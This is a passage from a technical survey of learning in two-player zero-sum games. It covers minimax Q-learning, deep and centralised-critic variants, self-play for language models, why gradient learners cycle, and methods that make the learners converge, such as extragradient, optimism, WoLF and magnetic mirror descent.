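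Littman trained two policies with minimax Q-learning and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. In each pair, one policy learned against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same design. Littman then froze all four policies and used Q-learning to train a separate challenger to beat each one. He measured how often each frozen policy won against the random player, a hand-written deterministic player, and its own challenger.

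| Frozen policy | Won against random player | Won against hand-written player | Won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-learning, random training opponent | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax Q-learning, learning opponent | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random training opponent | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, learning opponent | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The Q-learner trained against a learning opponent had the best record against the first two players but never scored against its challenger. Littman found that its defence happened to be perfect against the hand-written player. Good results against a few fixed opponents were therefore a poor measure of how exploitable the policy was. Ordinary Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

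The minimax policies did much better but fell short of the theory. The game is fair, so a fully trained minimax policy should break even against any challenger. The better one lost five of every eight completed games, and Littman's description of it as beatable "but only barely so" understates this. It probably needed more training. The game has 760 states, counting positions and possession of the ball, so the table has 19,000 entries. A million steps provide an average of about 53 samples per entry, spread very unevenly. The two minimax policies also scored differently against the hand-written player, although with unlimited training the choice of training opponent should make no difference. Littman suggests that when training is limited, a strong opponent helps because it leads play into the states that matter.

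### What the guarantee costs

The minimax policies beat the random player slowly, which the win percentages don't show. In 100,000 steps, the Q-learner trained against the random player won about 11,200 games, and the minimax learner with the same training opponent won about 6,500. The minimax learner chose its moves as if it faced an ideal defender, although the actual defender moved at random. Littman defends this caution by arguing that an opponent can trick an agent that keeps adapting into learning a poor policy and then exploit that policy.

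Minimax-Q also takes more computation than ordinary Q-learning because it solves a linear program in its innermost loop. Littman called this "somewhat problematic" and suggested approximate or iterative solutions, since the programs change slowly. The table is also larger, because its size depends on the product of the two players' action counts. In the soccer game, an ordinary Q-learner uses 3,800 entries, a fifth as many as minimax-Q. V-learning, a later algorithm, avoids the joint table by storing values for states alone.

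Finally, the learner must see what the opponent did. An evader that knows only that it escaped can't tell which of two entries to update. Zhang shows that when both players run the same algorithm, they can learn without seeing each other's actions. Each player uses only its own actions and payoffs and the states it visits, and the duality gap of the current policies shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that, under every pair of policies, play reaches every state within a bounded expected time. The guarantee is weaker against an arbitrary opponent. In that case, the learner approaches the value of a best response if the opponent's policy settles down.

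### Larger games

Wong and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had applied equilibrium methods mainly to small grid worlds. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) replaced the table with a neural network in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*. Their algorithm, Nash-DQN, controls both players during training. It stores every step with both players' actions, samples stored steps at random, and computes each target by solving a one-move game at the next state. A variant also trains an exploiter, an opponent that looks for weaknesses in the current policy and so pushes the main agent into states it would otherwise neglect.

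Ding and colleagues tried both versions on five two-player Atari games, cut to 300 steps each, and on a volleyball game. They then trained attackers against the finished policies, much as Littman had. The policies were harder to exploit than those from two established methods, NFSP and PSRO, which repeatedly train best responses to mixtures of earlier policies. Ding and colleagues argue that such methods treat the whole Markov game as one matrix game whose number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of states. Minimax Q-learning instead solves a small game at each state.

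A network is only approximately right, and Zhang bounds the effect of its errors. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound adds the largest duality gap that the policies leave in any state's one-move game to the largest difference between a state's estimated value and the true value of its one-move game. The duality gap in the full game is at most this sum times $2/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 200, so a total error of 0.01 allows a gap of 2 where total rewards run from 0 to 10.

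Other work has made the algorithm faster or analyzed how quickly it converges. Shreyas and Vijesh add the rewards from several further steps to each target, with weights that shrink quickly enough for the algorithm to converge to the same values, and report lower errors and shorter running times than recent alternatives. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) uses control theory to study the error after a finite number of updates. *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends such analysis to neural networks, for data generated by a given pair of policies.

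In 2025 Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, took up the problem of states that training never reaches. They study games in which only one player can act in each state, though the turns need not alternate. One example is a chase in which a cornered evader can no longer move. These games need neither randomisation nor a linear program. The table holds one entry per state and action, from the point of view of the player who moves, and the target is

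$$r+\sigma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\sigma$ is $1$ if the same player moves next and $-1$ if the turn passes to the other.

In a large game, training has to stop before it has covered every state. This is fairly harmless for a single agent, because the table entries for the states its final policy visits can still correctly predict that policy's reward. But an opponent may steer play into states the learner never explored and hold the learner's reward well below the table's prediction, as the pursuer at the fork did by switching to the left.

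Anderson and colleagues' remedy, opponent-informed exploration, starts from a list of policies that the learner should be safe against. Training games rotate through three pairings: one side's current policy against the other side's listed policies, the same with the sides swapped, and the two current policies against each other. Training stops only when play no longer reaches new states and the values in the table no longer change. The final values are then guaranteed against every policy on the list.

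The test used Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal board, in a scenario with about a billion states and a list of 16 hand-written policies for each side. Without the new exploration, the red side earned less than the values in its table against some of the listed opponents, while the blue side's values held only by chance. With it, both sides earned at least their table values against every listed opponent after about 500,000 games, which took about 20 minutes on a laptop processor. The guarantee covers only the listed opponents, so it is much weaker than that of a minimax value. Seeking this guarantee also made the policies more cautious in longer runs.

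### Critics that see the opponent's action

A centralised critic also takes both players' actions as input, but it estimates a different quantity. Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic, which estimates action values that guide the actor. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe and others, 2017) introduced MADDPG, the best-known centralised version. During training, each agent has its own critic that receives every agent's action. Each actor uses only its own observations, so the critics aren't needed after training.

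As noted earlier, this makes only the next reward and the next state stationary. In the critic's equation, the value of later play, $V^{x,y}(s')$, still moves with the opponent's policy:

$$Q^{x,y}(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^{x,y}(s').$$

MADDPG's training target is $r+\gamma Q(s',a',b')$, where $b'$ is the action that a slowly updated copy of the opponent's policy chooses at $s'$. If that policy changes, so does the target.

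For example, suppose an evader that escapes at one fork immediately reaches a second fork with the same capture rates, and always runs left there. There is no discounting. The pursuer raises its probability of guarding left at the second fork from 0.2 to 0.6, so the capture rate there rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The table gives the probability of capture at either fork for each pair of actions at the first fork.

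| Actions at the first fork | Critic, before the change | Critic, after the change | Minimax Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard left, run left | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.958 |
| Guard left, run right | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.665 |
| Guard right, run left | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.749 |
| Guard right, run right | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.916 |

All four of the critic's values change, although nothing has changed at the first fork. The minimax entries stay the same because they are based on the capture rate under optimal play at the second fork, which is 0.582.

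In long games, fixing the opponent's current action in the critic only slightly reduces the worst-case change in its values. When the opponent's policy moves by a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$, ordinary action values change by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, as shown earlier. Fixing the current action removes the effect on the present step but not on later ones, so the bound becomes $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound falls from 5 to 4.5.

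The design still has practical advantages. Stored steps stay usable because training can recompute $b'$ from the opponent's latest policy each time it samples an old step. The critic also has less noise to average out because its input includes the opponent's action. Both benefits are easiest to get in self-play, where the designer has access to both policies. With an unfamiliar opponent, the learner has to observe the opponent's actions and estimate the opponent's policy.

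Even with a perfect critic, the actor would not learn a minimax policy, because it improves against the opponent's current behaviour. At the fork, it would still switch from always running left to always running right once the pursuer's probability of guarding left rose above $4/11$. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although much later work uses the centralised critic.

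### A separate baseline for each role

Some self-play systems use no critic and learn from final results alone. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models this way on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a small poker game) and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and its instructions specify which role it has. The result is 1 for a win, $-1$ for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training method, REINFORCE, makes each response more or less likely in proportion to the result minus a baseline, an estimate of the usual result.

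A single baseline for both roles would be useless, because the two results of every game cancel and the average is always zero. But the roles may have very different prospects. Suppose the first player wins 90% of games and loses the rest, for an average result of 0.8. With a baseline of zero, the model strengthens almost everything it does as first player and weakens almost everything it does as second player, whether or not the moves were good. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate moving average $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$, and trains on

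$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

In the example, a win as first player now counts for 0.2 and a loss for $-1.8$. A constant baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning, only the noise around it. Here the mean square of the training signal falls from 1 to 0.36.

Training collapsed when Liu, Yu and colleagues removed these baselines. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, the score rose from 40% to 47%. The evidence is slightly inconsistent, since the two runs start from different scores and the paper dates the collapse to within 100 training steps in one place and after 200 in another. Even so, the drop in length is too large to be due to chance.

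Role baselines reduce noise and correct for an unfair starting position, but they don't stop the opponent from changing or push either role towards a minimax policy. Against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, the SPIRAL model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games at the three reported stages. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent keeps pace with the learner, but it can't show that the model is getting harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that keeps shifting towards whatever beats its own recent play would also keep beating its recent self slightly more often than not, even though it was cycling through the same strategies.

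## Why two adapting learners go round in circles

Suppose the two sides of the fork game take turns learning, and each finds a best response before the other starts. The pursuer begins by guarding right. The evader learns to run left, which cuts the capture rate to 0.4. The pursuer then learns to guard left, which raises it to 0.9. The evader switches to the right, which cuts it to 0.2, and the pursuer goes back to guarding right, which raises it to 0.8. Each round improves the learner's result, but the next four rounds repeat the first four. Learners that adjust their policies gradually also go round in circles, and their path has an exact solution.

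### The circle and the spiral

If the pursuer guards left with probability $p$ and the evader runs left with probability $q$, the capture rate is

$$0.582+1.1\,\big(p-\tfrac{4}{11}\big)\big(q-\tfrac{6}{11}\big).$$

Apart from the constants, this is the product of the two players' distances from equilibrium. The standard textbook game keeps only this product. The learner picks a number $x$, the opponent picks a number $y$, and the learner earns $f(x,y)=xy$ and the opponent loses the same amount. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$.

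In gradient descent-ascent, each player moves its own number in the direction that improves its payoff, at a speed equal to the slope. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ for the learner and $x$ for the opponent, so in continuous time

$$\dot x=y,\qquad \dot y=-x,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=2xy-2yx=0.$$

The two learners therefore circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. At the fork, if the evader runs left too often, the pursuer starts guarding the left more. The evader then shifts to the right, and the pursuer follows a quarter of a cycle behind.

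A computer has to move in steps. If both players update at once with step size $\eta$, the new squared distance is

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$ that is only 1.005, but over 100 steps it comes to $1.01^{50}\approx 1.64$. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, give the geometric reason: the gradient points along the tangent of the circle, and a step of any length along a tangent ends outside the circle.

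Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. One full turn multiplies the distance by about $e^{\pi\eta}$, which is 1.37 for $\eta=0.1$ and 1.03 for $\eta=0.01$. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't bring the pair inwards either. With a step size of $1/\sqrt{k}$ at step $k$, a common choice for keeping regret low, the distance after $n$ steps is exactly $\sqrt{n+1}$ times the starting distance. With $1/k$, it levels off at 1.92 times the starting distance, and the pair keeps circling ever more slowly.

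The order of the updates matters more. If the opponent waits for the learner's new $x$ before moving, $x^2+\eta xy+y^2$ stays constant, so for any $\eta$ below 2 the pair remains on an ellipse and never reaches the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, its distance from equilibrium varies by about 5%. Bailey and colleagues also prove that a player who updates in turn has bounded total regret whatever the opponent does, if each opponent policy is counted twice, once before and once after the player's own update.

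### Recurrence in larger games

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, extended the circle to a large family of learning rules, called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a score for every action: the total that the action would have earned so far. In a matrix game with payoffs $A$, the learner's scores $u$ and the opponent's scores $w$ change as

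$$\dot u=Ay,\qquad \dot w=-A^{\top}x.$$

The learner's policy is then

$$x=\arg\max_{x'}\big[\langle u,x'\rangle-h(x')\big],$$

where $\langle u,x'\rangle$ is the average score under policy $x'$, and the regularizer $h$ is a penalty that stops the policy from jumping to the action with the highest score. The opponent does the same with $w$. If $h(x)=\sum_a x(a)\log x(a)$, each action's probability is proportional to $e^{u_a}$, a rule known as multiplicative weights. A quadratic penalty gives gradient ascent. The penalty smooths each player's response but leaves the payoffs of the game as they were.

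The theorem concerns games with an interior equilibrium, one in which both players use every action with positive probability. For almost every starting point, there is a sequence of times $t_n\to\infty$ at which

$$\big(x(t_n),y(t_n)\big)\to\big(x(0),y(0)\big).$$

Play therefore returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence, after the mathematician who discovered it while studying how three bodies move under gravity.

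The proof first finds a quantity that learning conserves. Let $h^*(u)=\max_{x'}[\langle u,x'\rangle-h(x')]$ and

$$G=h^*(u)-\langle u,x^*\rangle+h^*(w)-\langle w,y^*\rangle.$$

The slope of $h^*$ at $u$ is the current policy $x$, so

$$\dot G=\langle Ay,\,x-x^*\rangle-\langle A^{\top}x,\,y-y^*\rangle=x^{\top}Ay^*-x^{*\top}Ay=V^*-V^*=0.$$

Both terms equal the value of the game because each side's equilibrium policy makes the other side indifferent between its actions. In the game $xy$, $G$ is half the squared distance from the origin. For multiplicative weights, $G$ is, up to a constant, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each player's equilibrium policy and current policy.

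The proof then follows a small cloud of starting scores. How fast the learner's scores change depends only on the opponent's policy, and so only on $w$. In the same way, the opponent's scores change at a rate that depends only on $u$. No score affects its own rate of change:

$$\sum_a\frac{\partial \dot u_a}{\partial u_a}+\sum_b\frac{\partial \dot w_b}{\partial w_b}=0.$$

By Liouville's formula, this sum is the rate at which the cloud's volume grows. The cloud can stretch and bend, but it can't shrink to a point, so its trajectories can't all converge.

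Since $G$ is constant, the differences between a player's scores stay within fixed bounds, and only these differences affect the policy. The copies of the cloud at times 1, 2, 3 and so on all have the same volume and lie in a bounded region, so two of them must overlap, say those at times $m < n$. If we trace both back by $m$, the cloud at time $n-m$ overlaps the original cloud, so some trajectories have returned. By Poincaré's theorem, almost all of them do.

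In games without an interior equilibrium, the players gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. Suppose the pursuer could also wait at the entrance, where it would catch the evader 10% of the time. The probability of waiting would fall to zero, and both players would keep cycling between left and right as before. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium, with no randomness in it.

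### Drift and chaos with real step sizes

In discrete time the conserved quantity grows, just as the circle became a spiral. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the divergence from an interior equilibrium never falls and that play moves towards the boundary, where some action has almost no probability. This also holds if the players use different regularizers or different step sizes, including decreasing ones. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that learners also end up near the boundary when they see only sampled actions rather than the opponent's exact probabilities.

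At the fork, gradient steps with $\eta=0.1$ take about 215 updates to push the pair from a distance of 0.1 to 0.364, which is far enough that the pursuer stops guarding left altogether at one point in the cycle.

The cloud of scores keeps a constant volume in continuous time, but *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) showed that it expands when the players use multiplicative weights with step size $\varepsilon$. Each update multiplies the volume by $1+C\varepsilon^2$, plus much smaller terms. Here $C$ is a variance that measures how much the payoff of one player's action depends on the other player's choice. It is zero only if the payoff is the sum of two terms, one for each player's action, in which case neither player needs to consider the other.

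For the fork game, $C=1.21\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, or about 0.069 at equilibrium. At that rate, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cloud doubles in volume in about 1,000 steps. This exponential growth can't last, because each score changes by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so the space the cloud can reach grows only as a power of time. At least some trajectories must therefore leave any region where every action keeps a fixed minimum probability.

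Because volume expands, small differences between starting points also grow. The Lyapunov time is how long a tiny difference takes to double, and Cheung and Piliouras show that it is at most a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$. They call this chaos and conclude that no one can usefully predict day-to-day play. That conclusion goes further than their theorem, at least for small games. The spiral of the game $xy$ also meets their definition of chaos, but its path is easy to calculate. With $\eta=0.1$, the gap between two paths that start close together doubles every 139 steps. The distance from equilibrium grows at the same rate, so the relative error never increases.

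### Why the average can still be right

The equation $\dot y=-x$ links the average of one player's choices to the other player's position:

$$\frac1t\int_0^t x(\tau)\,d\tau=\frac{y(0)-y(t)}{t}.$$

As long as $y$ stays bounded, the average of $x$ goes to zero, its equilibrium value, because deviations on one side of the circle cancel those on the other. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a general version using regret. In continuous time, a learner that starts with equal scores has a total regret of at most $\max h-\min h$, which is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for multiplicative weights with two actions. By the earlier link between regret and the duality gap, the gap of the two average policies is at most $1.39/t$ after time $t$.

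The policies in use can remain easy to exploit. If the fork players circle at a distance of 0.3, the pursuer's exploitability rises to 0.18 each time they go round, while the exploitability of its average policy goes to zero.

When both players update simultaneously in the game $xy$, averaging their iterates does not produce convergence. The average of $x$ after $n$ steps is $(y_0-y_n)/(\eta n)$, and $y_n$ grows exponentially. With $\eta=0.1$ and a starting distance of 1 from the origin, the pair is 145 away after 1,000 steps, and its average is about 1.45 away. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that the average diverges for simultaneous updates and converges for alternating ones.

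In matrix games, the average policies can still converge to equilibrium because probabilities are bounded. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied games with two actions per player, an interior equilibrium and a fixed step size. After finitely many steps, at least one player is always using a single action with certainty. The scores still spiral outwards, but each turn of the spiral adds only a constant to their distance from equilibrium and takes a time proportional to that distance, so $k$ turns take about $k^2$ steps. Each turn also adds a bounded amount of regret, so total regret after $T$ steps grows like $\sqrt T$. Average regret therefore goes to zero, and the average policies converge to the exact equilibrium.

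The average policy is awkward to compute and store for a neural network. A player in a matrix game only needs to keep a running average of its action probabilities. But averaging a network's weights doesn't average its policies, because the policy is a nonlinear function of the weights. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $\max(0,s)-\max(0,-s)$, which equals $s$. A second network with the same units in the opposite order also computes $s$. Averaging the two sets of weights position by position makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

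A designer could store every past network and pick one at random before each game, but this takes a lot of memory. Training another network to imitate this random mixture adds a source of error. Averaging the networks' action probabilities equally in each state gives the wrong policy in a game with several moves, because a policy that rarely reaches a state should count for less there.

The theoretical guarantees also weaken, because they require payoffs to be well-behaved functions of what the players adjust, and this fails when the players adjust network weights. Averaging weights can still help when the networks come from nearby points of one training run. Gidel and colleagues combined averaging with lookahead steps to train image generators against a second network, which improved standard quality scores by 4–6%.

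### Beating the latest opponent

A learner that goes in circles can keep beating its recent self. In the turn-taking example, the capture rate is 80% or 90% after each of the pursuer's rounds and 20% or 40% after each of the evader's, but neither has a better policy than it had four rounds before.

The underlying problem is non-transitivity. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a symmetric game as transitive if, whenever policy 1 beats policy 2 and policy 2 beats policy 3, policy 1 also beats policy 3. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play relies on transitivity, because it treats a win over the latest agent as a sign of strength against all the earlier ones. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part,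 in which the result is the difference between the two players' skill ratings, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents.

Their disc game is purely cyclic. An agent is a point $v$ in a disc, and its result against $v'$ is $v_1v'_2-v_2v'_1$. Suppose that at each step, self-play freezes a copy of the agent and takes one gradient step against it. The step is $\eta(v_2,-v_1)$, at right angles to $v$, so the agent follows the same spiral as the pair in the game $xy$. It beats its predecessor every time, by $\eta(v_1^2+v_2^2)$. But with $\eta=0.1$ it has gone more than halfway round after 32 steps, and from then until step 63 it loses to its original version.

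Ratings can hide this cycling. In the Elo system used in chess, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. If 100 successive agents each beat the one before at that rate, and no one tested them against even older ones, the last would appear to be about 3,500 points stronger than the first, even if training had gone in circles.

It is less clear how often this happens in real games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a cycle among three successive self-play agents for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%, though the paper's text misnames the last pairing. The 54% result is weak evidence because evenly matched agents could produce it by chance in 100 games, the minimum played for each pairing. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in records of human games from two online platforms. It found a shape like a spinning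 top, with the most cycles at middling strength and few among the strongest and weakest strategies. *JiangJun* found the same pattern in Xiangqi. A win over the latest opponent is therefore probably least informative in the middle of training.

### When the game changes as well

So far the payoffs have stayed fixed and only the players' policies have changed. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs vary periodically while the equilibrium stays the same. In continuous time, the learners' policies are still recurrent, but their averages may not converge to the equilibrium.

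Suppose the payoff in the game $xy$ drops to zero for half of each day, and the active half lasts just long enough for the learners to circle the equilibrium once. They then stay at their starting point for the rest of the day, so their average position is half-way between the starting point and the equilibrium. The average payoff is still correct, and Fiez and colleagues prove that in two-player matrix games of this kind it always converges to the average value of the games in the cycle.

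If the equilibrium moves over time, the players' average strategies can fail to converge. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024), in *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium*, show that the players behave like a pendulum pushed repeatedly by an outside force. If the game repeats at the same speed as the learners circle, each push adds to the swing. In their version of matching pennies, a two-action guessing game, the equilibrium probabilities move by only 0.025 either way. At matching speeds, this carries play from the centre to the edge in about four and a half cycles, and the average doesn't converge. At other speeds, the path is complicated but the average is correct. If the strength of the interaction also varies, problems can also arise when the learners circle a whole number of times per cycle of the game.

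Remedies that work equally well in a fixed game can also perform differently when the payoffs change. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) compares two of them. The extragradient method takes a trial step and uses the gradient at that point, while optimistic gradient descent-ascent corrects each step with the previous round's gradient. In periodic games with a shared equilibrium, extragradient converges exponentially fast, but the optimistic method can diverge because its correction comes from a round with different payoffs. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) extends this result to players that choose probabilities. Both methods converge if the payoffs approach fixed values faster than $1/t$.

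Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, avoid the cycling by giving the players different rules. One player uses mirror descent, a family that includes gradient descent and multiplicative weights, and the other plays an exact best response each round. At the fork, the evader's best response switches when $p$ passes $4/11$. The pursuer's gradient is $+0.5$ below that point and $-0.6$ above it, so it always points towards the equilibrium. The pursuer is doing gradient ascent on its worst-case capture rate, which has a single peak. With a fixed step size of 0.1, $p$ keeps jumping back and forth within 0.06 of the peak, and with suitably shrinking steps it settles there.

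Zhang and colleagues prove that the mirror-descent player's current policy, not just its average, approaches minimax play even as the payoffs change. In their tests on a random game with 100 actions for one player and 200 for the other, the method worked with decreasing step sizes but not with constant ones. It needs a new best response in every round, which takes little computation in a matrix game but requires solving a whole decision problem in a Markov game. The opponent's policy need not converge. The proof also requires the learner's equilibrium policies to approach a limit, so it doesn't cover the permanently moving equilibria that Fujimoto and colleagues studied.

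## Training methods that make both policies settle

In the game $xy$, two gradient learners spiral outwards because each responds to a position the other is already leaving. Several changes to the learning rule make them spiral inwards instead. The current policies then approach equilibrium, so the designer no longer needs to average policies over time.

### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method, which uses the gradient at a trial point, is one such change. In $xy$ the trial step leads to $(x+\eta y,\ y-\eta x)$, so the real step from the original point is

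$$x\leftarrow x+\eta(y-\eta x),\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta(x+\eta y).$$

This adds $-\eta^2x$ and $-\eta^2y$ to the plain gradient step, which moves both numbers towards zero. Each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 when $0<\eta<1$. With $\eta=0.1$, 100 updates reduce the distance to 0.61 times its starting value, while 100 plain simultaneous steps increase it to 1.64 times its starting value.

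The optimistic method avoids the trial step by reusing the previous round's gradient:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta\big[y_k+(y_k-y_{k-1})\big].$$

The bracketed term is a forecast of the opponent's next position, assuming the opponent repeats its last move. The opponent forecasts $x$ in the same way. After 100 updates with $\eta=0.1$, the distance is again 0.61 times the original.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews what theorists have proved about matrix games in which each player sees what each of its actions would have earned. For both methods, the duality gap of the current policies shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds in the worst case. The optimistic method also converges exponentially in any particular game, but its speed depends on the game and may be very low. Anchored versions, which add a weakening pull back towards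 the starting point, reach $1/T$, the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients. Optimism helps some learning rules less than others. The last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, although its average converges at a rate of $1/T$.

Cai and colleagues get around this by having the players play their averages. Each player privately runs an ordinary algorithm that produces policies $\hat x_1,\hat x_2,\dots$, but in round $t$ it plays the average $\bar x_t$ of the first $t$ of them. The private algorithm needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's private policy $\hat y_t$, which the opponent never played. Since payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, subtraction recovers the answer:

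$$A\hat y_t=t\,A\bar y_t-(t-1)\,A\bar y_{t-1}.$$

Suppose, for example, that running left at the fork leads to capture with probability 0.60 against the pursuer's average after nine rounds, and 0.61 against its average after ten. The probability against the pursuer's tenth private policy must then be $10\times0.61-9\times0.60=0.70$. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private algorithm, the policies actually played converge at a rate of $1/T$, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. The method suits policies that are short lists of probabilities, but neural network policies are still difficult to average.

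### Unequal learning speeds

In each quarter of the circle, the losing player's number moves towards zero and the winning player's moves away from it. For example, when $x$ is positive and $y$ is negative, the learner is losing and reduces $x$, while the opponent lowers $y$ further to win more.

Bowling and Veloso's 2002 WoLF rule, short for "win or learn fast", uses this pattern. A player takes large steps when it is losing and small ones when it is winning. It counts as winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would. In $xy$, suppose losing players move $k$ times as fast as winning ones. With very small steps, the distance from equilibrium then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt k$ in each quarter turn and $k^2$ in each full turn. With $k=2$, a quarter of the distance is left after a full turn if both players follow the rule,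 and half is left if one follows it and the other moves at a constant speed.

A player that doesn't know its equilibrium policy can instead compare its current policy with the average of its past policies, as WoLF-PHC does. Bowling and Veloso's proof covers only repeated games with two players and two actions each, in the limit of very small steps.

A permanent difference in speed doesn't have the same effect. In $xy$ it only stretches the circle into an ellipse. But in the fork game, probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1, and this limit helps the slower player. Suppose the evader's steps are 100 times as large as the pursuer's, and both are tiny. The evader may keep swinging between running left 9% of the time and all of the time, but the pursuer ends up within 0.045 of its equilibrium probability, so its exploitability stays below 0.03. The 0.045 bound shrinks in proportion to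 the square root of the ratio of the pursuer's step size to the evader's.

An evader that learns fast enough plays close to a best response at every moment, so the slower-learning pursuer is in the same position as the mirror-descent player described earlier. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich used this idea in 2020 to prove that two-timescale policy gradient, in which one player learns much faster than the other, finds near-minimax policies in zero-sum Markov games. Their guarantee covers the slow player, and it holds on average over training rather than for the final policy.

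### A pull towards a reference policy

Another remedy penalises each player for straying from a fixed policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call this fixed policy the magnet and their algorithm magnetic mirror descent. In each round a player with policy $\pi_t$ moves to

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big],$$

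where $q_t(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy, $\rho$ is the magnet and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, each term has a separate job. The sum favours actions that earn more. The term with $\alpha$ keeps the policy near the magnet, which for a uniform magnet means keeping it random. The term with $1/\eta$ keeps the new policy near the current one and so limits the size of the update. The solution has a simple form:

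$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is multiplicative weights, which cycles. Unlike the regularizer in the recurrence theorem, the magnet changes the payoffs, by subtracting a penalty in every round for the player's distance from $\rho$.

To see the effect in $xy$, put the magnet at the equilibrium $(0,0)$ and measure distance by squares. In continuous time,

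$$\dot x=y-\alpha x,\qquad \dot y=-x-\alpha y,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=-2\alpha(x^2+y^2).$$

The terms that drive the rotation cancel, as they did before, and only the pull remains. The pair still circles, but its distance from equilibrium shrinks exponentially. In discrete steps the update is

$$x\leftarrow\frac{x+\eta y}{1+\alpha\eta},\qquad y\leftarrow\frac{y-\eta x}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

The numerators give the same outward step as before, which multiplies the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$, and the denominators divide the squared distance by $(1+\alpha\eta)^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, the pair spirals inwards if $\alpha$ is above about 0.05 and outwards if it is below.

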